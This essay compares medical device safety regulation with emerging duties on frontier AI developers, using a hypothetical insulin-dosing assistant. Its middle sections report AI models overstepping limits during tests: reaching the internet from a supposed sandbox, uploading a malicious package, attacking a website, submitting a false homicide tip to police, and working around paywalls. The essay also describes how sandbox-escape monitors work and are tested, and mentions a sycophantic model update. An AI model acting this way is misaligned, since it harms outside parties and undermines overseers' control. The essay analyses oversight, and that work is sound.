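Suppose a patient tells an insulin app that her morning glucose was 115. The app records 150 and calculates too high a dose, and she loses consciousness. Her daughter phones the manufacturer. Under ISO 13485, the call is a complaint even if she doesn't call it one, because it alleges a fault in the safety or performance of a released product. The manufacturer records the software version, the date, what happened and who reported it.

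The manufacturer then has to investigate or write down why it decided not to. If it investigates, it might replay the recording, check what the software stored, and search for other patients whose spoken readings the software got wrong.

The manufacturer may have to tell the FDA before the investigation ends, because the duty to report begins when information reasonably suggests that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A report is not an admission of fault. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. If the daughter had noticed the wrong number before the injection, the manufacturer would probably still have had to report it.

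| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | The manufacturer, to the FDA | 30 calendar days after becoming aware |
| A reportable event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | The manufacturer, to the FDA | 5 working days after becoming aware |
| A death that a device may have caused in a hospital or similar facility | The facility, to the FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days after becoming aware |
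| A correction or removal of a product to reduce a risk to health | The manufacturer, to the FDA | 10 working days after starting it |

The 30-day reporting period begins when any employee learns of the event, so it begins when a support agent reads a message about it, even if the agent then forgets the message.

Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) addresses the cause of the error, so correcting this one patient's record would not be enough. If the app transcribed her number incorrectly and never read it back, the manufacturer might add a read-back, test whether patients notice a wrong number, and check that the new step causes no other problems. Some weeks later, the manufacturer would check the logs again to see whether the errors had stopped.

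Fixing a dangerous fault in software already on patients' phones is normally a recall. The FDA uses the word for repairing a product in place as well as for taking it back, so a software recall may consist of an update and a notice. The agency sorts recalls into three classes. In Class I there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, in Class II the harm is temporary or reversible or the chance of serious harm is remote, and in Class III harm is unlikely. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one.

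The manufacturer also reopens the risk file. If it assumed the app would mishear 1 reading in 100,000 and the logs show 1 in 8,000, the hazardous situation is about 12 times as likely as estimated. The residual risk that a manager accepted before release may no longer be acceptable.

### What reaches the FDA

The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), but many arrive late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined more than four million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days and about 14% arrived later, most of those after more than six months. The rest had missing or invalid dates, so the database doesn't show whether they were on time.

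A report filed on time can still contain too little information to be useful. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that the AI might have been involved in 108 of them (25%), while another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found fewer than 1,000 reports on the roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for the great majority of the reports, so most devices had few or none. Some may have few because they are safe, and many are new. The American Hospital Association counted over 1,240 authorized AI devices by late 2025, most of them from the previous three years, according to RAPS's *Industry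 groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

But many AI errors also produce no visible event to report. If software overlooks a tumour on a scan and the radiologist agrees with it, nothing visibly malfunctions, and the patient may not learn of the tumour for a year. Babic and his colleagues argue that the FDA designed its reporting system around malfunctions and injuries, whereas an AI model can work exactly as built and still perform poorly on patients who differ from those in its training data. The American Hospital Association makes a similar complaint in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, asking the agency to update its reporting system to account for the factors that affect an AI model's integrity.

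Recalls are a second kind of evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 AI devices authorized by November 2024 to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (about 6%) had 182 recalls in total, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which suggests that testing before release missed faults that soon appeared in use.

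These figures do not measure injuries, and a recall can mean that a company's monitoring worked. Lee and his colleagues also found that most of the recalled devices had undergone little or no clinical evaluation. This is a reason to want more clinical evaluation, but the comparison can't show that a clinical study would have caught the faults, because some of them may have had nothing to do with the AI.

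The TruDi Navigation System illustrates how hard it is to identify a cause from reports. It shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, and its maker added AI to it in 2021. Reuters found in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026) that the FDA had received eight reports about the device in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 in the years after. The later reports described at least 10 injuries, including two strokes, and most alleged that the system had misled surgeons about an instrument's position.

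Nobody has established that the AI caused these injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, and MAUDE does not record how many operations used the device, so a rise in reports could partly reflect a rise in use. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters that no credible evidence linked the AI to the injuries. Investigators can't settle the question from the database alone; they would need the number of operations with each version, and the recorded and actual instrument positions in each case.

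### One report every four weeks

In the risk file for the hypothetical assistant, wrong answers cause 5 serious harms a week. Suppose that users, relatives or doctors report 1 in 20 of them to the developer. (This figure is also invented.) The developer then receives

5 × 1/20 = 0.25 reports a week,

or one about every four weeks. On average, 20 people have come to serious harm for each report that arrives. Since reports arrive irregularly, there is also a 37% chance that a given four weeks will bring none at all.

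The developer can't work out the number of harms from the reports unless it knows what share of harms people report. One report every four weeks would also be consistent with 25 serious harms a week if people reported 1 in 100. A fall in reports could mean that the assistant has become safer or that the complaint form has become harder to find.

Reports also reveal changes slowly. Suppose an update doubles the number of people the assistant seriously harms, from 5 to 10 a week. Over 12 weeks, the developer would expect 6 reports instead of 3. If it investigated when it received 7 or more, it would detect the doubling only 39% of the time, and it would investigate about 3% of the time when nothing had changed. Over a full year, it would expect 26 reports instead of 13, and a threshold of 20 would give it a 90% chance of detecting the doubling. By then the assistant would have seriously harmed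 about 520 people.

Asking users directly would not help much. The developer would expect to find only 0.05 serious harms even if it contacted the people behind 10,000 randomly chosen questions and all of them replied. It would do better to look for wrong answers, as in the staged release, and use the risk file to estimate how much harm they cause. A serious injury should still trigger an investigation, because it may reveal a route to harm that is missing from the risk file.

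### What labs watch

Labs monitor conversations automatically, usually with classifiers, and also study use in bulk. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that summarizes conversations and groups them by topic, so that analysts can see patterns without reading individual chats. The assistant's developer could use a tool like this to learn that a million people a week were asking about insulin. It would be much less useful for catching a particular wrong answer, because a summary such as "user asks about evening dose" leaves out the dose itself.

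User feedback exposed the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but users may still give a thumbs-up to a clear, friendly answer that recommends a dangerously high drug dose.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on misuse. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report, for example, described a criminal who used the company's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand money. Reports like this help other companies recognize an attack. They seldom cover honest users who receive bad answers, and the lab chooses which cases to include, so a reader can't calculate a rate from them.

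Labs can search for failures on a scale that few device makers could match. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for tests in which models had reached the open internet. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four cases. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

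Across 481 million transcripts, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless ones would produce about 4,800 false alarms. Staff could check that many, but not the 4.8 million that a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 would produce. Developers therefore have to keep false alarms very rare, which usually means missing more of the real cases.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes corrective steps much like a device maker's. Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a sandbox (a walled-off test environment), or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched transcripts of other recent internal evaluations for similar cases, as a CAPA investigator would. It found no model that had broken out of its sandbox to reach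 outside systems. Models had used several misconfigurations, but none of these had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published an account of unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that models exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that the owners charged for. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

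The case that drew most attention began on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending information to the police. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

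Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the company said these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A device engineer would call this a fault in the design inputs. The task could lead the model to almost any page on the web, so no list of forbidden actions could be complete. Anthropic could instead have listed the permitted actions, such as reading pages and filling in forms on test sites, and used conventional software to block everything else.

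The police department's system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, so the known damage was small. A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the tip, and the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The deadlines for medical device makers are much shorter, at 30 days for reporting a serious injury and 5 working days for an urgent danger, but they would not have applied because the model was not a medical device, nobody was injured, and Anthropic was reporting to the police, not the FDA.

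The device deadlines also start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, most of the 81 days passed before anyone at the company knew, and the company told the police no more than about 19 days after finding out, which would have met a 30-day deadline.

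A reporting deadline would therefore have done little to shorten the delay. It can even discourage a company from looking for failures, since the deadline applies only once someone notices one. Device rules reduce this incentive by requiring manufacturers to collect information after release, but they set no maximum time for discovering a fault. For an agent that acts on real websites, a lab could set its own limit, for example by reviewing every action within 24 hours if it sends data outside the company. In the insulin example, an 81-day delay would mean about 58 serious harms before the developer told anyone.

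The monitors that Anthropic built for test environments might also have missed the tip. Claude had internet access because the task required it, so there was no escape to detect. A monitor would have needed to recognize that an ordinary-looking form submission was false and would reach a real police force.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It could test the monitors by planting known examples of unwanted actions in transcripts, much as the insulin developer would test an automatic grader. If it planted 60 independent examples and the monitors caught them all, Anthropic could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 1 in 20 actions of the same kind.

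Anthropic's account includes the model's name, its instructions and the message it sent, which is more than many reports in the FDA's MAUDE database contain. But Anthropic decided what to investigate and publish, and outsiders have no list of incidents to check the account against.

### Trading premarket evidence for monitoring

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether closer monitoring could justify "greater premarket uncertainty" and described several forms it could take. A manufacturer could periodically repeat its premarket benchmarks and compare the results with the original thresholds, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watch for gradual changes in performance. Innolitics reports that the FDA also asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work.

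All of these would find faults without waiting for an injured patient to complain, which makes the proposal stronger than it would be if the FDA relied on MAUDE. An earlier paper from inside the agency, *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, had already argued that repeated monitoring where people use a product should be central to health AI. A model that works well in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients.

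The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and model developers among others, wrote that the FDA's expectations should rise in proportion to risk and take account of a product's safeguards, test results and postmarket controls. It warned against sharp boundaries because manufacturers would design products to fall on the easier side of them. It also asked for examples of when a shadow deployment would give evidence reliable enough to support FDA review. The Chamber's position supports letting evidence from different stages count together, and it would favour the trade for products whose errors do limited harm.

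Provider groups were more concerned with who would be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, since they say the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. One weakness of releasing a device with less evidence is that doctors and patients will be the first to encounter its faults, and a doctor who has to check every answer is doing part of the manufacturer's testing. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's paper makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring but adds that clinicians, hospitals and insurers may have a role.

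When the FDA asked in 2025 about monitoring AI devices in general, the industry trade group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" and argued that existing quality rules provided robust mechanisms for monitoring, MedTech Dive reported. That position may be reasonable for a device with full premarket evidence. But if the FDA required less premarket evidence and added no monitoring duties, patients would bear more risk with no compensating benefit.

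The FDA may also hesitate to rely on postmarket data. Lenz points out that older FDA guidance already allowed such data to fill some gaps for premarket approval and De Novo devices where questions about effectiveness remained, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. She also thinks the new monitoring ideas may need legal powers that the agency lacks. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA might end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

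Whether the trade is safe depends on how much harm a fault can do before someone finds and corrects it. Suppose again that an update to the hypothetical assistant doubles its error rate, causing 5 extra serious harms a week. The next table compares three ways of detecting the increase, assuming that graders recognize every wrong answer. All the figures are invented.

| Monitoring method | Time allowed | Chance of detecting the change by then | Extra serious harms by then |
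|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for reports, with 1 in 20 harms reported | 52 weeks | 90% | 260 |
| Clinicians grade 1,000 random answers a week | 10 weeks | 84% | 50 |
| Clinicians grade 10,000 random answers a week | 1 week | 84% | 5 |

Even with the best of these methods, five people would be seriously harmed, and repairing the fault would take more time. Monitoring could reasonably replace part of the premarket evidence for an assistant that suggests creams for poison ivy. For one that recommends insulin doses, the developer would need strong evidence before release as well as monitoring, or would have to limit the new version to a small share of users while clinicians graded its answers. TEMPO already accepts monitoring in place of some premarket evidence, but it excludes devices with a potential for serious risk.

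The FDA would also need a remedy for companies that promised to monitor their products but did so poorly. It can keep a device off the market when the manufacturer fails to produce premarket evidence, but by the time monitoring is neglected, the manufacturer already has customers and revenue. The agency could make the permission temporary, so that it expired unless the manufacturer submitted adequate monitoring results by a fixed date. Patients who depended on the device would need notice and an alternative before it was withdrawn.

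## Applying device-style duties to general-purpose models

The FDA can impose monitoring duties only on medical devices, and the hypothetical assistant has so far not qualified as one. Its developer may still have duties under newer laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union and California already require developers of these models to manage severe risks, describe a model when they release it and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. These duties all resemble those of device makers, but the laws focus on catastrophes, and none of them requires a developer to wait for a regulator's approval.

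### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Systemic risks are those that come specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers.

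In July 2025 the AI Office published a code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they choose to sign the code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code most relevant here.

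A signatory first writes a framework, much like the labs' own frontier safety frameworks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The signatory sets acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, usually as measurable tiers of capability, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, since tests may not reveal everything a model can do.

The signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead, and withdraw or recall it if necessary. This commitment has no exception for a race against careless competitors, and in that respect it is stricter than the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and can revise them if it records how and why and sends the AI Office the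 new version.

Before releasing a model, the signatory prepares a Model Report, which is closer to a device submission than a system card is. It includes:

- how the company expects people to use the model, how the model should behave, and its system prompt
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- the methods and results of the evaluations, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one
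- any available reports by outside evaluators, or the reason for not using any
- how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The random examples help a reader judge what a test measured, but they are too few to reveal rare failures. If a model fails in 1 run out of 10, five examples have a 41% chance of including a failure. If it fails in 1 run out of 1,000, the chance is about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

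The office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days late if it promptly supplies an interim one. The office may therefore start reading the report after the public has started using the model, whereas the FDA normally finishes reviewing a device before the first sale.

### Changes and incidents under the code

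A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. This can happen because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do, because people are using it differently, or because an incident or a better test has cast doubt on the original assessment. If the signatory is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

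OpenAI's sycophantic update would probably not have triggered a new report before release, because the company did not know how much the model's behaviour had changed, and flattery is not obviously a systemic risk. The FDA's rule is broader, since it treats every software modification as a design change.

The code also has a counterpart to the 510(k) predicate. If a company shows that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model for a given risk, it has lighter duties for that risk, for example on giving outside evaluators access. The reference model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. US device law made a similar allowance for devices already on sale in May 1976, when Congress introduced premarket review. In both systems, later products can be judged against one that no regulator examined.

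The deadlines for incidents depend on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

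The deadlines for a first report are all shorter than the FDA's usual 30 days, and they run from when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must then report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers.

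This scheme would probably not require the developer to assess the invented insulin errors. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must consider other risks, including those to public health, only if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities. Dosing errors probably are not, because much weaker models also answer questions about insulin.

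Yet a death from a wrong dose appears to fall under the ten-day rule. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, so the developer could not be certain. It might have to report individual injuries from a hazard even though it never had to estimate the hazard's overall rate.

### The first EU enforcement cases

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began with new models and extends to older ones in 2027, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

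The first formal investigations may open soon. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and entered other organizations' systems, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). The victims were Hugging Face and three other firms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that investigations could open as early as December.

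Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to tests run during a model's development, partly because the Act has an exemption for research (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to assess risks during development, but a voluntary code cannot give the Commission powers that the Act withholds. If the exemption covers these tests, a lab's model could break into another company's systems during one without the lab breaching any of its duties under the Act.

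### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, as KPMG notes. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) explains that the final amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* goes further, describing the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The two laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single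 incident. The insulin injuries in the hypothetical assistant example would fall below that threshold.

Large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. New York also requires a report for a substantially modified version, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

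The New York report must state the model's intended uses, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance. The phrase comes from device regulation, but in the New York report it does not determine what evidence the developer needs. The assistant's developer could list "help with writing, coding and everyday questions" without having to show that the assistant does any of these safely.

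California allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, and New York allows 72 hours. According to IRMI, New York's form will include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the state expects reports of some failures before release. Large developers there must also identify themselves and their owners to the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Device makers similarly register with the FDA and pay it fees.

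California's penalties are modest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports a cap of $1 million per violation. An earlier, stricter bill would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation. For a hypothetical model with a computing cost of $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million. The earlier bill also required annual independent audits.

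In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require such outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditors examine a developer's compliance programme. They can find that a lab broke its own rules, but they could also pass a lab whose rules are weak.

The next table compares the main device duties with their nearest counterparts.

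| Device duty | EU code of practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Define the intended use | Describe expected uses and intended behaviour | State the intended uses |
| Keep a risk file | Assess systemic risks against the company's criteria | Large developers publish a framework for catastrophic risks |
| Test the product | Evaluate capabilities and tendencies relevant to systemic risks | Large developers disclose the results of catastrophic risk assessments |
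| Obtain approval before sale, for most devices of more than minimal risk | **Absent:** the AI Office only receives a report | **Absent** |
| Control changes | Reassess before releasing a change that undermines the justification | Publish a new report for a substantially modified model |
| Monitor after release | Required, with access for outside evaluators | **Absent** as a general duty |
| Report incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
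| Undergo routine inspection | **Absent:** the AI Office can request records and evaluate models | **Absent** |
| Trace each requirement and hazard to a safeguard and test | **Partial:** the report describes risks, safeguards and tests | **Absent** |

### Quality-management standards for AI

Device makers carry out their duties through a quality management system, and standards bodies have written similar standards for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organization sets AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibility, audits itself and corrects problems. Its controls include verification and validation, but an organization can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

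Outside auditors can certify an organization under this standard, but the certificate covers the organization's management system and does not show that a particular model recommends safe insulin doses. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025, several months before three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse.

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, and European standards bodies drafted a standard, prEN 18286, to support that duty. The standard does not apply to general-purpose models as such.

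### Proposals modelled on the FDA and the FAA

Several researchers want general-purpose models to require a regulator's approval. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed this in *Safe Before Sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They argued that developers should have to prove their models safe, and that a regulator should examine the evidence directly at several points between development and use. Fees from the industry would pay for this.

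*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the American research group AI Now Institute, traces much of the FDA's power to its control over market entry, which gives companies a strong reason to produce evidence they might otherwise never collect. The FDA also assesses both the safety and the effectiveness of drugs. A lab that disclaims medical use would find it hard to show that its model is effective.

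Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most detailed scheme. It begins with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. The manufacturer had tested its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. A medical benchmark can fail in the same way as the manufacturer's tests if it scores answers on clarity and sympathy but not on whether the dose is correct.

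Salvador based the scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training exceeded a large amount of computing power, in four stages:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts how its capabilities will develop and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place. The regulator then authorizes the training.
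2. During training, which the regulator monitors, it lists specific requirements for deployment, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the requirements.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

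The second stage would supply the traceability that current laws lack. A reviewer could pick any requirement and find the experiment that tested it.

Salvador cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. Certification accounts for part of that record, but pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance crews also keep flights safe. And an airliner has a much narrower purpose than a general-purpose model.

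### The bills before Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | What the developer must meet | Distinctive feature |
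|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Approval before releasing an advanced model | A full licensing system |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | The least prescriptive of the three |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

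The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to device regulation. Whether a law requires approval or only lets a regulator block a release matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. A regulator that can only block a release has to act in time to stop it, whereas an approval requirement holds the model back until an official acts, which gives the developer a strong reason to provide clear evidence early.

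The 1938 drug law was a compromise between these positions because it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 and required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as effectively formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. A statute could still add published criteria and a right of appeal, but its value for insulin users would depend on those criteria. A regulator that looked only for dangerous capabilities could approve the assistant without checking any of its dosing answers, and some users might then wrongly take the approval to mean that its medical advice was safe.

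Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic published the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 about ten weeks apart. At that pace, it would release roughly eight more versions before the main rules applied.

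None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The first FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That month, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to keep states free to go further and to have the government, not companies, set binding standards.

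### What a regulator would approve

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that a simple version of approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly. A drug has a fixed composition, and a trial can measure an agreed endpoint, such as a fall in HbA1c. A model is harder to define as a product because training, instructions and tools all change what it does. Some of its possible harms are so unfamiliar that nobody can assign them a probability, and some could spread between systems. Several companies may also share the work of building and deploying a model.

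A regulator could avoid part of this problem by approving a model against a short list of hazards, each with its own endpoint, instead of certifying it as safe in general. For biological weapons, the endpoint might be how much more the model helps someone with basic training than existing sources do. For the assistant's insulin answers, it could be the invented limit of one serious harm per 10 million questions. A company that later built an insulin app on the model would need separate evidence for the app.

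This reply narrows what an approval certifies, but somebody still has to choose the hazards. According to Salvador, the main difficulties of approval include writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them. Nobody would test for a hazard missing from the list. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. Early approvals should therefore probably cover few hazards and expire after a fixed time, so that the regulator can add to the list.

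### Harm before release and weights after it

Approval at release would come too late to prevent harm during development, such as the breach at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. The SAFE AI Act and Salvador's scheme address this problem by placing checks earlier. Under the EU code, companies also run lighter evaluations at set points during development, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power.

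Earlier checks are harder to enforce because a company running an unapproved model on its own servers is harder to detect than a product on sale. Salvador lists such secret internal use as a major challenge. Evaluators inside the company and employees who can report violations safely would help. SB 53 already protects whistleblowers at large labs, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. Enforcing earlier checks would mean much closer supervision than most device makers face before a 510(k) clearance.

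A regulator can't recall published weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, so the check before publication has to be stricter than for a hosted model. Testers should assume that someone will remove the model's safeguards. The developer could also offer the model only through its own servers at first, a kind of staged release that the EU code lists as a possible safeguard.

A strict check would also delay the benefits of open weights, which let outside researchers study a model and let a device maker keep a fixed version. It could not stop a developer in another country from publishing a similar model. For insulin, though, the app that uses the model can provide much of the protection, for example through a fixed calculator, and a regulator could still hold the app's maker responsible.

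### Delay and cost

A slow review can lead to injuries if it delays an improvement. Using invented figures, suppose the assistant causes 5 serious harms a week, and a regulator takes 13 weeks to review each update and catches every bad one. A good update would halve the weekly harms, so the delay causes 13 × 2.5, or about 33, avoidable harms. A bad update released without review would double the weekly harms, adding 5 a week until someone noticed.

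| How quickly monitoring would detect a bad update | Harms prevented by stopping one bad update | Share of updates that must be bad for review to prevent more harm than it causes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 50 | More than 39% |
| 1 week | 5 | More than 87% |

With good monitoring, a 13-week review of every update would therefore be hard to justify. Review would be easier to justify if it took days instead of months, or if a single failure could kill thousands of people, since finding the failure a week later would not save them. A plan authorized in advance, like a PCCP, could reserve the long review for changes that create new hazards.

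The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a related objection, that frontier AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. The pace of change is a good argument against writing particular benchmarks into a statute, but a weaker one against device-style duties, because ISO 13485 leaves the choice of tests to the maker.

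### Large firms and small ones

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. A hypothetical $20 million submission would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. Large labs could therefore benefit from such rules, even while publicly resisting them.

Legislators have mostly responded with thresholds. New York reserves several duties for large developers, and the EU code allows smaller companies to file simpler reports. The first FRONTIER Act covered developers with substantial spending on AI research and development. A supporter quoted by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office said this would let smaller innovators spend their time building instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

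A fixed threshold can soon cover the wrong companies. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. As training methods improve, models below the threshold can also gain capabilities that once required much more computing power. A regulator would need to update the threshold regularly and be able to cover models below it based on their capabilities.

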